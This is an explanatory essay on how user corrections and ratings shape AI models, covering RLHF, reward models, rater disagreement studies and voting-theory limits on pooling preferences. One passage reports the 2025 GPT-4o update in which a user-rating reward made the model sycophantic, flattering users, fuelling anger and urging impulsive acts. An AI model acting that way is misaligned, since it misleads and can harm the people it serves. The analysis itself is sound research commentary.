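# Whose corrections should count when users disagree about what an AI model got wrong

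## What happens to a correction that a user gives a model?

People who use an AI model such as ChatGPT often correct it, which here means signaling that an answer was wrong. They type a complaint, press a thumbs-down button, or save an instruction for next time. When the mistake is a false date or a broken line of code, the users who notice it mostly agree on the repair. But people also ask these models about marriage, money, religion and the care of their parents, and on such questions one user may object to the answer that another wanted. The company that develops the model can combine many people's corrections into one model that everybody uses (pooling). It can change the answers for one user only, based on that user's instructions, history or profile (personalization). Or it can decline to act on some corrections.

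### How ratings become behaviour

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers train it on an enormous quantity of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts the next word or piece of a word well. The resulting base model continues text but does not converse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how a strong base model completed the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. A model with further training wrote two sentences about Bush and his terms of office, then stopped.

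Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is one part of that further training. Developers first train the base model on sample questions with good answers, so that it answers a question instead of continuing it. People then compare pairs of answers to the same question and mark the better one. Developers use those comparisons to train a second program, the reward model, to predict how good people would judge an answer to be. For a question *x* and an answer *y*, it returns a score *r(x, y)*. In the last step, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the reward model saves labour because people rate a limited number of answers and the reward model rates the rest.

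The usual way to fit the scores goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Bradley and Terry. It treats the probability that a person prefers answer *y* to answer *y′* as

$$P(y \text{ over } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of about 73%, and a three-point lead about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

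*r(x, y)* has no input for the person asking, so two people who ask the same question get the same scores for the same answers, however different they are. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) lists among the method's presumptions that one model can successfully represent the preferences of many users. The scores also reflect preference rather than truth. As Lambert points out, the answer a rater picks is only better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong.

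RLHF is now only part of this later training. For mathematics and code, developers now rely heavily on answers that a computer can check, and AI models supply much of the feedback that people used to give. But nobody has an automatic check for whether a son should look after his father at home, so questions like that still require somebody's judgement.

### How far a correction reaches

Of the ways to correct a model, a reply in the chat affects the least. The model processes the conversation so far each time it answers, so "you forgot that he has dementia" changes the next answer but, on its own, nothing outside that conversation. Such replies are very common. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 real conversations and found that feedback made up more than half of the messages in the later turns. Most of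 it was negative, and praise was rare. Users rephrased the request, pointed out an error with or without saying how to fix it, or asked for something missing.

A saved instruction in ChatGPT applies to all of the user's new conversations until the user changes or removes it, according to OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026). Memory, a feature that carries information from earlier conversations into later ones, can have a similar effect without the user writing a rule. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a system that draws on past chats, saved details, files and connected apps such as email, and that lets users read and correct a summary of what it holds. Neither is perfectly reliable, so a user may have to repeat a correction even after the model has remembered it. OpenAI's own score for how well memory follows a user's preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, according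 to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*.

Other corrections change the model for everybody. The clearest case is corrections from paid raters, who usually work through a data vendor and follow long written instructions. They rate which of two answers is better on a scale of perhaps five or eight points, and developers then typically reduce the rating to a simple preference for one answer over the other. Lambert treats a contract of about $500,000 as small. He also lists as an open question whether these workers apply the preferences in the instructions or their own.

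Ordinary users' corrections can also end up in training data. OpenAI may train its models on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. Even then, it may use an entire conversation if the user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, likewise stores the whole related conversation when someone rates an answer. OpenAI may also use saved instructions to improve the model for other users unless the user turns this off, according to its *Custom instructions for ChatGPT*, and it may use remembered details while the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. OpenAI exempts business accounts by default. A correction that a user meant only for herself may therefore have some small influence on the answers that strangers get. The size of that influence is hard to judge because these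 documents describe what the companies may do with a correction but not how much weight they give it.

User ratings can have a considerable effect on a model's behaviour, as one OpenAI update showed. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The changes included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In its early diagnosis, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (agreeing with users who should have been corrected or challenged). It also said that user ratings sometimes favour more agreeable answers. Before the release, a few expert testers had felt that something was slightly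 off, but users in a small trial had liked the update, and OpenAI decided to follow the users' judgement.

Users can also correct a model by complaining, if their complaints lead the company to change it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how users protested that GPT‑4o had become obsequious. On a Sunday, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and the next day it began to restore the older version. Some users' ratings had helped to change the model for everyone, and complaints from others then led OpenAI to reverse the change, even for people who preferred the new version. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which still means combining many users' judgments, and also to introduce more personalization.

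Two users can save opposite instructions and each get the answers they asked for. Their disagreement becomes a problem for the developer when both of their corrections go into training one reward model. The corrections then push the same score in opposite directions, and the resulting score applies to both users and to millions of others.

### Fact, value and taste

Martin and Nora are two invented users. Each works full time and has a father in his eighties who lives alone and has started to fall. Each asks the same model whether to move him into a care home. Because a model's answers vary from one run to the next, it suggests a good home nearby to Martin, but suggests that Nora give up her job and look after her father herself. Both press thumbs-down. Martin writes that the model was wrong to suggest the home, because children owe their parents care. Nora writes that it was wrong to suggest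 she give up her job.

What sort of disagreement is this? A dispute is one of fact if evidence could settle it: whether people who have fallen twice are safer in a home, say, or what a home costs. It is one of taste if the two sides can differ without either thinking the other mistaken, as when one reader wants a short answer and another wants a long one. In a dispute of value people disagree about what matters, or about what they owe one another. They might agree on all the evidence and still disagree, and yet each will usually think that the other has got something wrong. (Whether there are moral facts that make one of them right is a further question, and the distinction does not depend on the answer.)

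A single correction can mix fact, taste and value, and people seldom separate them. If they did, a mistake of fact could be fixed for every user and a matter of taste only for the user who raised it, leaving only disputes of value to argue about. Martin's complaint looks like pure value, but it may rest on a belief that residents of care homes decline quickly, which may be false of the homes near him. He may also have disliked how briskly the answer moved from his father's falls to the monthly fees. Nora's complaint may be about her right to a working life, or it may come from a calculation about her pension that the model got wrong. Neither of them has separated these reasons, and the thumbs-down doesn't record any of them.

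Researchers who work on personalization also fail to separate taste, value and fact. In *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose that a model should follow each user's preferences within limits set by universal values (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness). One of their examples is the question "What happens after death?". The preferred answer for a non-religious user describes the end of brain activity, and the one for a Christian user promises eternal life through faith in Christ. The difference is partly one of taste, since one user wants comfort and the other wants clinical detail, and partly one of value. But whether anybody survives death is a question of fact. If the model asserts one view to one user and the opposite view to another, it tells at least one of them something false, which violates the proposed limit of honesty.

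### What users notice that an AI evaluator misses

Before a developer worries about conflicting corrections, it needs some reason to think that users' corrections are useful. Liu and colleagues had a strong model rewrite answers that users had complained about, once with the complaint in view and once from scratch. In one of their two datasets, a reward model preferred the version written with the complaint in only 19% of pairs when it could not see the complaint, and in 48% when it could. Training on the complaints helped on a set of short questions but not on longer, harder ones. Praise could also mislead, because some users praised a model for going along with requests it should have refused. They concluded that feedback from real users is noisy to learn from.

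Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (September 2026) put much of the blame on the evaluator in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They started with good answers to 500 hard questions, mostly in mathematics and programming. A model then made four faulty versions of each answer, each with one error planted in a different way, for a total of 2,000 cases. In one example, a missing condition makes a database command delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. The same model wrote simulated user feedback for each error, and the researchers added 1,000 complaints from real conversations. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) revised every faulty answer twice, once with the feedback and once without it, and a stronger model judged whether the problem was gone.

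| Cases | Model revising the answer | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | large | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors | small | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Real complaints | large | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints | small | 26% | 53% |

(For the small model on planted errors the paper's running text has slightly different figures, 42.7% and 77.9%.)

More surprisingly, when only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge often failed to pick it. On real complaints, the judge, which saw both revisions but not the feedback, picked the fixed one in 34% of the large model's 215 cases and 54% of the small model's 274. On planted errors, the figures were 54.6% and 80.8%. Revisions made without feedback tended towards polish, such as better formatting or a smoother tone, and the judge seems to have rewarded the polish. The large model was also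 worse at judging errors it could not have repaired unaided: it picked the right revision in 72.2% of those cases, against 87.7% where it could make the repair alone. If that holds generally, a developer who replaces users' corrections with an AI evaluator's verdicts will tend to lose the corrections the model most needed.

The planted errors provide the stronger evidence here. Human checkers and the automatic judge agreed closely about whether those errors were fixed (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), but on the real complaints the kappa was only 0.24. The test on real complaints is also somewhat circular, because "fixed" meant that the revision did what the user had asked, and only one of the two revisions was written with the request in view. These problems make the 34% much less certain than it looks.

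Models also fix more errors when the user explains how to fix them. On a sample of 400 planted errors for each model, feedback that only marked the answer as wrong raised the share of errors fixed by about 3 percentage points for the large model and 10 for the small one. In the main experiment, feedback that explained the remedy raised it by about 9 and 32 points.

To filter out personal preferences, Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked a model whether each real complaint should apply to all future users with the same question. A complaint counted as relevant if it identified a factual error, a flaw in logic, a safety problem or crucial missing information, and as irrelevant if it was purely subjective or specific to that user's situation. The model judged 47.9% of the complaints relevant. A person reviewed 165 of its verdicts and found 86.1% correct and 7.3% incorrect, but did not know the subject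 well enough to judge the rest.

This filter is sensible for errors of fact and matters of taste, but it has no label for disputes of value. Martin's complaint could count as relevant, on the ground that the answer left out a crucial point, what children owe their parents, and then Nora will hear about that duty too. Or it could count as subjective, and then the filter will treat it like a request for a shorter answer. The study's own example of subjective feedback is a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, but for many vegans that is a moral conviction, not a taste. The reviewer used the same two definitions as the model, so the 86.1% doesn't measure how often the model misclassified disputes of value.

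## How much do users disagree, and does it matter whose ratings train the model?

Disputes of value like the one between Martin and Nora would matter little to a developer if they were rare, or if the people who rate answers split over them in the same proportions as users do. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), the first large attempt to check, collected conversations and ratings in late 2023 from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they agreed that various qualities were important in a model. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with little spread. Sharing the user's values averaged only 54, and those ratings roughly followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 26, which puts about a third of people below 28 or above 80. So users who disagree about the care of parents may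 also disagree about whether the model should take their side.

The participants then talked to 21 models about topics of their own choosing and rated the answers. Some happened to ask almost the same question. For instance, seven religious and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists. People who asked similar questions still preferred different answers, but there were few such groups. To measure disagreement properly, researchers needed to show many people the same questions and answers.

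### Sixty everyday questions

For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026, first released in 2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta had the polling company YouGov recruit 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 everyday requests, such as how to get over stage fright or "Help me talk to my mom." Each participant saw 20 of these and picked a favourite from four short answers to each. One answer was the default from Llama 3.3, a Meta model. The researchers selected the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced.

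Most of the opposites came from two dimensions that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel found in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, ties between parents and children, respect for authority, national pride) to secular-rational ones, which favour reason and individual choice. Martin's view of what children owe their parents would count as traditional. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security and go with low trust in outsiders, to self-expression values, which stress personal autonomy, tolerance and a say in decisions. A participant scored 1 for choosing a secular-rational or self-expression answer, 0.5 for a balanced one and 0 for a traditional or survival one. Each person's position on a dimension was the average of their scores on it.

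Zhang and colleagues then put the same requests to 21 models, and another model, GPT-4o, judged where each answer fell relative to the balanced one. People's scores spread out on both sides of the middle. In English, the models' scores lay almost entirely on the secular-rational and self-expression side, and only 41% of people scored at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions. The other 59% leaned further towards traditional or survival answers, on at least one dimension, than any model did. The 41% figure does not mean the models gave that share of people the answer they would have picked.

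The finding is also less reliable than it looks. The researchers left out every case in which somebody chose the default Llama answer, because that answer usually leaned the same way as the other models and so gave one set of values two of the four options. People chose it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. An American who preferred the default answer to most questions was therefore scored only on the rest. Counting the default answers shifted people's scores towards self-expression, although many people in every country still leaned towards survival values.

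Each score is also based on few choices. American participants saw about seven questions on each dimension, and fewer than three of those choices remain once the default choices are removed. Averages of so few choices vary widely by chance. If everyone picked at random among the remaining answers, about 15% of people would score below 0.25 on a given dimension and another 15% above 0.75. If the lowest model score were exactly 0.5 on both dimensions, about 40% of these random pickers would count as matched. The participants surely didn't pick at random, but we can't tell from these scores how much of the spread between participants would reappear in a second survey.

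People differed within each country, but the five countries looked much alike. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because the requests were about ordinary matters such as stage fright, whereas the World Values Survey asks about abortion and God. Making a separate version of a model for each country would not settle many of these differences.

### Why similar answers hide disagreement

The evidence that the models were uniform is stronger, since each model answered every request 20 times. The models tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may score differently. Uniformity matters for training because raters can only choose among the answers they see. When the researchers sent GPT-4o the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times, it began every reply with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. One rater may think people should get back to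 work and another that idleness is good for them, but neither can express this by choosing among those four replies. They will choose by length or tone instead, and the developer will record that as their preference.

The formula that turns reward scores into predicted choices has the same limitation, because it depends only on the difference between two scores, *r(x, y) − r(x, y′)*, and whatever the two answers have in common cancels out. If every answer to Martin recommends a care home, the reward model can't learn what he thinks children owe their parents, however many ratings it is trained on.

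Developers usually get their candidate answers by running a model several times with some randomness in its word choice. More randomness did not reliably produce more varied values. Averaged over the models, a set of four answers contained at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time and at least one survival answer 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues then asked a model to write all four answers at once and to make them "represent diverse values". The shares rose to 60% and 53%, although the researchers mentioned neither traditional nor survival values in the instruction. They call this method negatively correlated sampling, because having one kind of answer in the set makes another of the same kind less likely.

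To see whether the variety helped, they trained two Llama models towards each of the four sets of values. GPT-4o acted as a rater who always preferred the answer closest to the chosen values, then judged whether the trained model expressed those values more than the original did. A result of 50% would mean no change. When they trained the smaller model towards traditional values with a common method, it won 49% of comparisons after learning from one model's ordinary answers, 56% after learning from the answers of 21 models, and 81% after learning from a single model's varied answers. Across all the runs that adjusted the models' weights, ordinary answers gave results between 43% and 68%, and varied answers gave results between 55% and 96%.

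Using the same judge as rater and examiner would be a flaw in a test of whether the models now suit real people. Here it makes the negative result stronger, since even a perfectly consistent rater could barely teach the models anything through ordinary answers. The positive result is weaker, as the researchers admit, because they tested only these two dimensions. They went on to collect 233,319 comparisons of varied answers from 3,603 paid raters, and published them as the Community Alignment dataset. (The answers those raters chose in English were barely more agreeable towards the user than the ones they rejected, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026).)

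### Which groups rate differently?

Bland answers were not a problem in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which used answers from a small "uncensored" model from 2023, one without safety filtering. The researchers sometimes told the model to answer as somebody who believes in patriarchy, as a Republican voter, or with empathy. All the questions were about gender, and many came from collections meant to provoke bad answers. One question was why Australian women were "so aggressive and stupid", and the model replied that nobody had guided or corrected them.

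The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five answers and rated, on a five-point scale, how strongly they agreed that each answer was toxic, stereotyped, emotionally aware, sensitive and helpful. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers, with about three people rating each answer. Raters disagreed in 85.3% of cases.

We can learn very little from that number, because any difference on the five-point scale counted as disagreement. If three people all consider an answer toxic but are each as likely to tick "agree" as "strongly agree", they would all tick the same box only 25% of the time. The other 75% would count as disagreement, even though all three hold the same opinion.

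The differences between groups are more informative. Ali and colleagues write that men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, but the extended version of their paper shows that men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower (an odds ratio of 0.82). To make the odds ratios easier to picture, the last column below shows roughly what share of the other group would agree with a statement if half of the comparison group did.

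| Group, and comparison group | Statement about the answer | Odds ratio | Share agreeing, if 50% of the comparison group agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, women | toxic | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men, women | stereotyped | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives, liberals | emotionally aware | 1.27 | 56% |
| Conservatives, liberals | sensitive | 1.28 | 56% |
| Black, White | emotionally aware | 1.44 | 59% |
| Black, White | sensitive | 1.58 | 61% |
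| Aged 51–60, aged 18–30 | helpful | 0.59 | 37% |

The researchers tested 70 results, and only these seven were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce three or four, but several of the seven are too strong for chance to be a likely explanation. Black participants rated toxicity and helpfulness much as White participants did, so they don't simply agree with statements more readily. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on anything, which fits the similarity between countries in the Meta survey.

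Members of the same group did not agree much with each other either. Ali and colleagues measured this for toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and was 0.38 among both men and women. A developer who knew a user's sex, politics and ethnicity would still struggle to predict how that user would rate an answer. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes disagreement in tests of mental-health safety to the raters' frameworks and norms rather than demographics.

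### Noise or information?

Suppose Nora gives an answer 40 out of 100 and Martin gives it 70. Whether a developer should care depends on where the 30 points come from. Person *i*'s rating of answer *j* can be written as

$$s_{ij} = q_j + v_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

where *q* is what people in general see in the answer, *v* is this person's stable departure from that view, and *e* is an accident of the moment, such as tiredness or a misreading. If the 30 points come from *v*, the disagreement is information about what Nora and Martin want. If they come from *e*, it is noise, and a developer who builds a separate model for each of them will be fitting it to accidents. One rating from each person cannot separate the two. A second rating from the same person can, because *v* stays the same and *e* changes.

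In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched existing data for cases where one person had rated nearly the same exchange twice. They found 683 such pairs in PRISM, and in 20% of them the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54.

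They argue that these are different kinds of failure. Nobody has deep convictions about a greeting, so the three scores reflect no preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. The rater of the Kanye reply probably did have relevant views, and gave a high score when the reply seemed balanced and a lower one when it seemed evasive. Of 44 cases in which identical exchanges received clashing scores, the researchers grouped 25 with the greeting and 14 with the Kanye reply. They attributed four to misreading or confusion about the task, and only one to a real but unsettled opinion. These proportions apply only to the clashes, and in four-fifths of the PRISM pairs the scores did not clash.

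Repeating the question also doesn't show whether raters disagree because they understand it differently. If Martin takes "helpful" to mean informative and Nora takes it to mean comforting, each may rate consistently, and they will keep disagreeing even if they have the same values. A clearer question would help more in that case than a personal model for each of them.

Inconsistent raters can change the majority's verdict as well as make it less clear. In a second dataset, where 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to a model, the less consistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower than the other half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict flipped for 18.6% of the requests. Part of this may be arithmetic, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers have not shown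 that removing these raters produces a better model. They found that sex, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't avoid it by recruiting different kinds of people.

Ali and colleagues take the opposite view, that disagreement is mostly informative. Their main evidence is an experiment in which they trained seven small models on the toxicity ratings, handling conflicts between raters in five ways. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' new answers from 0 to 1.

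| What the researchers did with conflicting ratings | Change in toxicity after training |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings of each answer | −0.229 |
| Took the most common rating | −0.158 |
| Took one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only answers with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than taking a majority vote did. Ali and colleagues conclude that majority voting suppresses minority views and that disagreement dismissed as noise may be a safety signal.

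The results fit the opposite conclusion about as well. Averaging, the standard remedy for noise, did almost as well as keeping every rating. Majority vote did about as badly as using one person's rating. That is expected with three raters and five boxes, because often no two raters tick the same box, and the researchers then broke the tie at random. The unanimous set did worst, but if raters disagreed about 85% of the answers, it contained only about 260 of the 1,761, while keeping every rating provided 5,475 judgements for training. The experiment also measured success by one AI judge's toxicity assessments, which would give a method no credit for preserving minority views about what is toxic.

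A developer who has several ratings of an answer should not reduce them to one winning label. That loses useful information if the disagreement is real, and removes less of the noise than using all the ratings would if it isn't. In a related experiment that supports this, training on the full five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 with three points and 0.198 with only "agree" and "disagree".

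### Does it matter who the raters are?

Random variation largely cancels out across hundreds of people, so the differences between groups in Ali's ratings are probably not noise. The researchers also trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'.

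These effects are small compared with the effect of the training method. With a combined set of toxicity and emotional-awareness ratings, one algorithm reduced toxicity by 0.159 and another by only 0.020. The differences between groups are also not a ranking of the groups. Women were quicker to call an answer toxic, and liberals and White participants were slower to call one emotionally aware, so in each case the AI judge gave the better score to the model trained on the stricter group's ratings. Two human experts had checked that judge on only 50 answers, with 85% agreement. Nobody asked Black or conservative participants which of the finished models they found more emotionally aware, and they might well have preferred the ones trained on their own ratings.

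Kirk and colleagues came closer to asking that. They used the PRISM ratings to simulate a small group of participants choosing one model for everybody, then checked how well the choice suited other people. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that people in general rated lower. Models chosen by 100 American men tended to be worse for the American sample as a whole than models chosen by a representative group of 100 Americans. A group of 100 White Americans did slightly better than a representative group by the whole sample's average rating, but non-White participants were worse off, which a developer looking only at the average would miss.

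Even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of getting a participant's top rating when compared with other models' answers, so choosing it would leave most people with a model other than their favourite. The rest didn't necessarily object to it, since someone who ranks an answer second may be quite content with it. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes a similar point about training, where several acceptable answers can be reduced to one selected target. Picking a favourite doesn't record whether the alternatives were nearly as good or, as with Martin and the care home, wrong, and a developer needs to know which before deciding how to count the votes.

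Outsiders can rarely check whose ratings a developer has used. After 2022, major model developers virtually stopped reporting their raters' backgrounds and training, according to research cited in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025).

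## How can conflicting corrections be combined into one verdict?

Even a developer with ratings from a fair sample of its users must decide how to count them. Training fits a reward model's scores to the recorded choices, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula. If a share *p* of raters chose answer A over answer B, the gap that fits best is

$$r(A) - r(B) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If users prefer answer A to answer B by 55 to 45, the gap between the two scores is ln(55/45), or about 0.20, which accurately reflects the vote. But the developer then trains the language model to earn high scores. Because A always scores higher than B, the model would give everyone answer A unless something constrained it.

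In practice, developers penalize a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. For a model that started out giving A and B equally often, the best trade-off between score and penalty is

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\lambda}$$

where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, the model gives answer A 55% of the time, matching the vote. With λ = 0.1 it gives A 88% of the time, and with λ = 0.05, 98%. A narrow majority of raters can end up with nearly all of the answers.

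The gap of 0.20 also doesn't show why the vote was close. It would be the same if all 100 raters were torn and each picked A 55% of the time, or if 55 were certain of A and 45 were just as certain of B. Nobody minds much which answer they get in the first case, but in the second, choosing A gives 45 people an answer they think is wrong.

### How a third answer changes the winner

Suppose 100 users ask whether to move a frail father into a care home, and the developer collects their rankings of three answers. Answer A tells the user to look after him at home. Answer B recommends a good care home nearby. Answer C makes the same recommendation but rambles. Fifty-five users agree with Martin and rank A over B over C. The other 45 agree with Nora and rank B over C over A, because they would rather read a rambling answer than be told to give up a job.

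| Comparison | Votes |
|---|---|
| A against B | 55 to 45 |
| A against C | 55 to 45 |
| B against C | 100 to 0 |

A wins both of its contests. But if we add up each answer's votes, B has 145, A has 110 and C has 45. This is the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. (The usual version gives two points for each first place and one for each second place, which produces the same totals.)

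*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a reward model fitted in the standard way ranks answers by their Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs of answers drawn uniformly at random, and scores that can take any value. In the example, the best-fitting scores are about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C. With these scores, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 63% of users will choose B over A, but only 45% do. One score per answer can't match all three results, and the unanimous vote for B over C raises B's score.

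If the developer removes C, A wins again by 0.20, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

B may be the wrong winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists a known failure of the Borda count, which is that it can pass over an option that beats every other one head-to-head. But nobody ranks B last, while 45 people rank A last. An answer that everyone finds tolerable may be a better default than one that 55 people like and 45 reject.

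However, this defence treats a low rank as a sign of strong dislike, and here A is last partly because the developer happened to include a bad copy of B. If the developer had included a rambling version of A instead, A would have won by 155 to 90. The result therefore depends on which candidate answers the developer generated, and in the Meta experiments those answers leaned heavily towards one set of values.

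The Borda result is not always a problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the reward model ranks answers exactly by average satisfaction if people's departures from the average view are random and follow the same distribution for every answer. Pooling therefore works well when disagreement is noise, but it causes problems when some people value an answer highly and others reject it.

Developers can build a reward model that reports such splits. The same researchers trained models to return a range of likely scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tested this on ratings Anthropic had collected under two sets of instructions, one asking which answer was more helpful and the other which was less harmful. In one version of the method, the content of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness ratings and 77% for the harmlessness ratings, but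 only 53% when the two sets were combined. The method had therefore detected a conflict that nobody had labelled.

They then scored answers by the low end of the range, which penalizes answers that divide people. On requests written to trick a model into giving harmful help, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, while the best model using the low end did so 13% of the time. Accuracy on helpfulness dropped only from 68% to 66%. However, this conflict came from two sets of instructions, not different values. With Martin and Nora, the same scoring method might favour an answer that avoids the question.

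### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Could a better rule avoid reversals like the one that C caused? The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule can meet a short list of reasonable demands. Suppose there are at least three options and at least two voters, who may rank the options in any order. The rule must turn their rankings into one collective ranking without cycles (if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C). It must also meet three conditions:

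- If everybody ranks A above B, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders A and B.
- No single voter's ranking always decides the result.

The Borda count breaks the second condition, since adding or removing C changes the order of A and B. A majority vote on each pair satisfies all three conditions but can produce a cycle. If one user ranks A over B over C, another B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Scores can't represent that result because they always put the answers in a single order.

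Arrow's theorem applies only partly to reward models. Gârbacea (2026) points out in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that the theorem concerns rankings of separate options, whereas RLHF fits continuous scores to choices that vary by chance. Voters also choose from a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write an enormous number of answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* adds that the model itself changes as the ratings come in. A developer also doesn't need a full ranking of the possible answers, only an answer for the model to give.

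More importantly, Arrow's voters can only rank the answers. A developer can ask people to score each answer from 0 to 100, as Kirk's PRISM study did, and average the scores. Averaging never produces a cycle, and removing C can't reverse the order of A and B unless somebody changes their scores for those two. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply because averaging uses how strongly each person prefers one answer to another, which the second condition forbids. But averaging assumes that Martin's 70 means the same as Nora's 70, and nobody knows how to check that.

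Gârbacea concludes from the theorem that no way of combining different preferences is neutral between values. This is a weaker claim than that pooling is hopeless, which the theorem doesn't prove. The care-home example supports Gârbacea's conclusion without the theorem, because a developer sides with Nora by choosing the Borda count and with Martin by choosing head-to-head majorities.

### How far can a pooled model fall short?

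We can't tell from rankings alone which of those choices serves users better. Suppose we could measure how much each user values each answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both situations below would produce the rankings in the care-home example.

| | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First situation:** the 55 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| the 45 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| average of all 100 | 0.55 | 0.945 | 0.225 |
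| **Second situation:** the 55 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| the 45 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 |
| average of all 100 | 0.955 | 0.505 | 0.43 |

In the first situation, the majority hardly cares whether it gets A or B, so A is much worse than B. In the second, the minority hardly cares, so B is worse than A. If people always chose the answer they valued more, no counting rule could distinguish the two situations.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much users can lose because of this. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any model could have given users to the average value the trained model gives them. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while a distortion of 2 means users may get only half the possible value.

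One approach assumes that each user makes some inconsistent choices, following a personal version of the Bradley-Terry formula. This version replaces the gap between two scores with the gap between the two answers' values to that user, multiplied by a number β. The higher β is, the more reliably choices follow values. The inconsistency helps the developer because people waver more between answers they value almost equally, so how often they choose one answer over another gives some information about how much they care.

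That information isn't enough to remove the problem. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

even with unlimited users. Gölz and colleagues suggest picturing a user who, faced with the best and worst possible answers, picks the worst 1% of the time. This makes β about 4.6 and the bound about 2.34.

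To see where the loss comes from, suppose 10.5% of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. Everybody else values the special answer at 0 and each of the many others at 0.05. The small group picks the special answer 99% of the time. The large group only slightly prefers the others, so it still picks the special answer 44% of the time. Overall, the special answer wins half of its comparisons, and so does every other answer. A developer can't identify the special answer from these results, even though its average value is 2.34 times that of any other.

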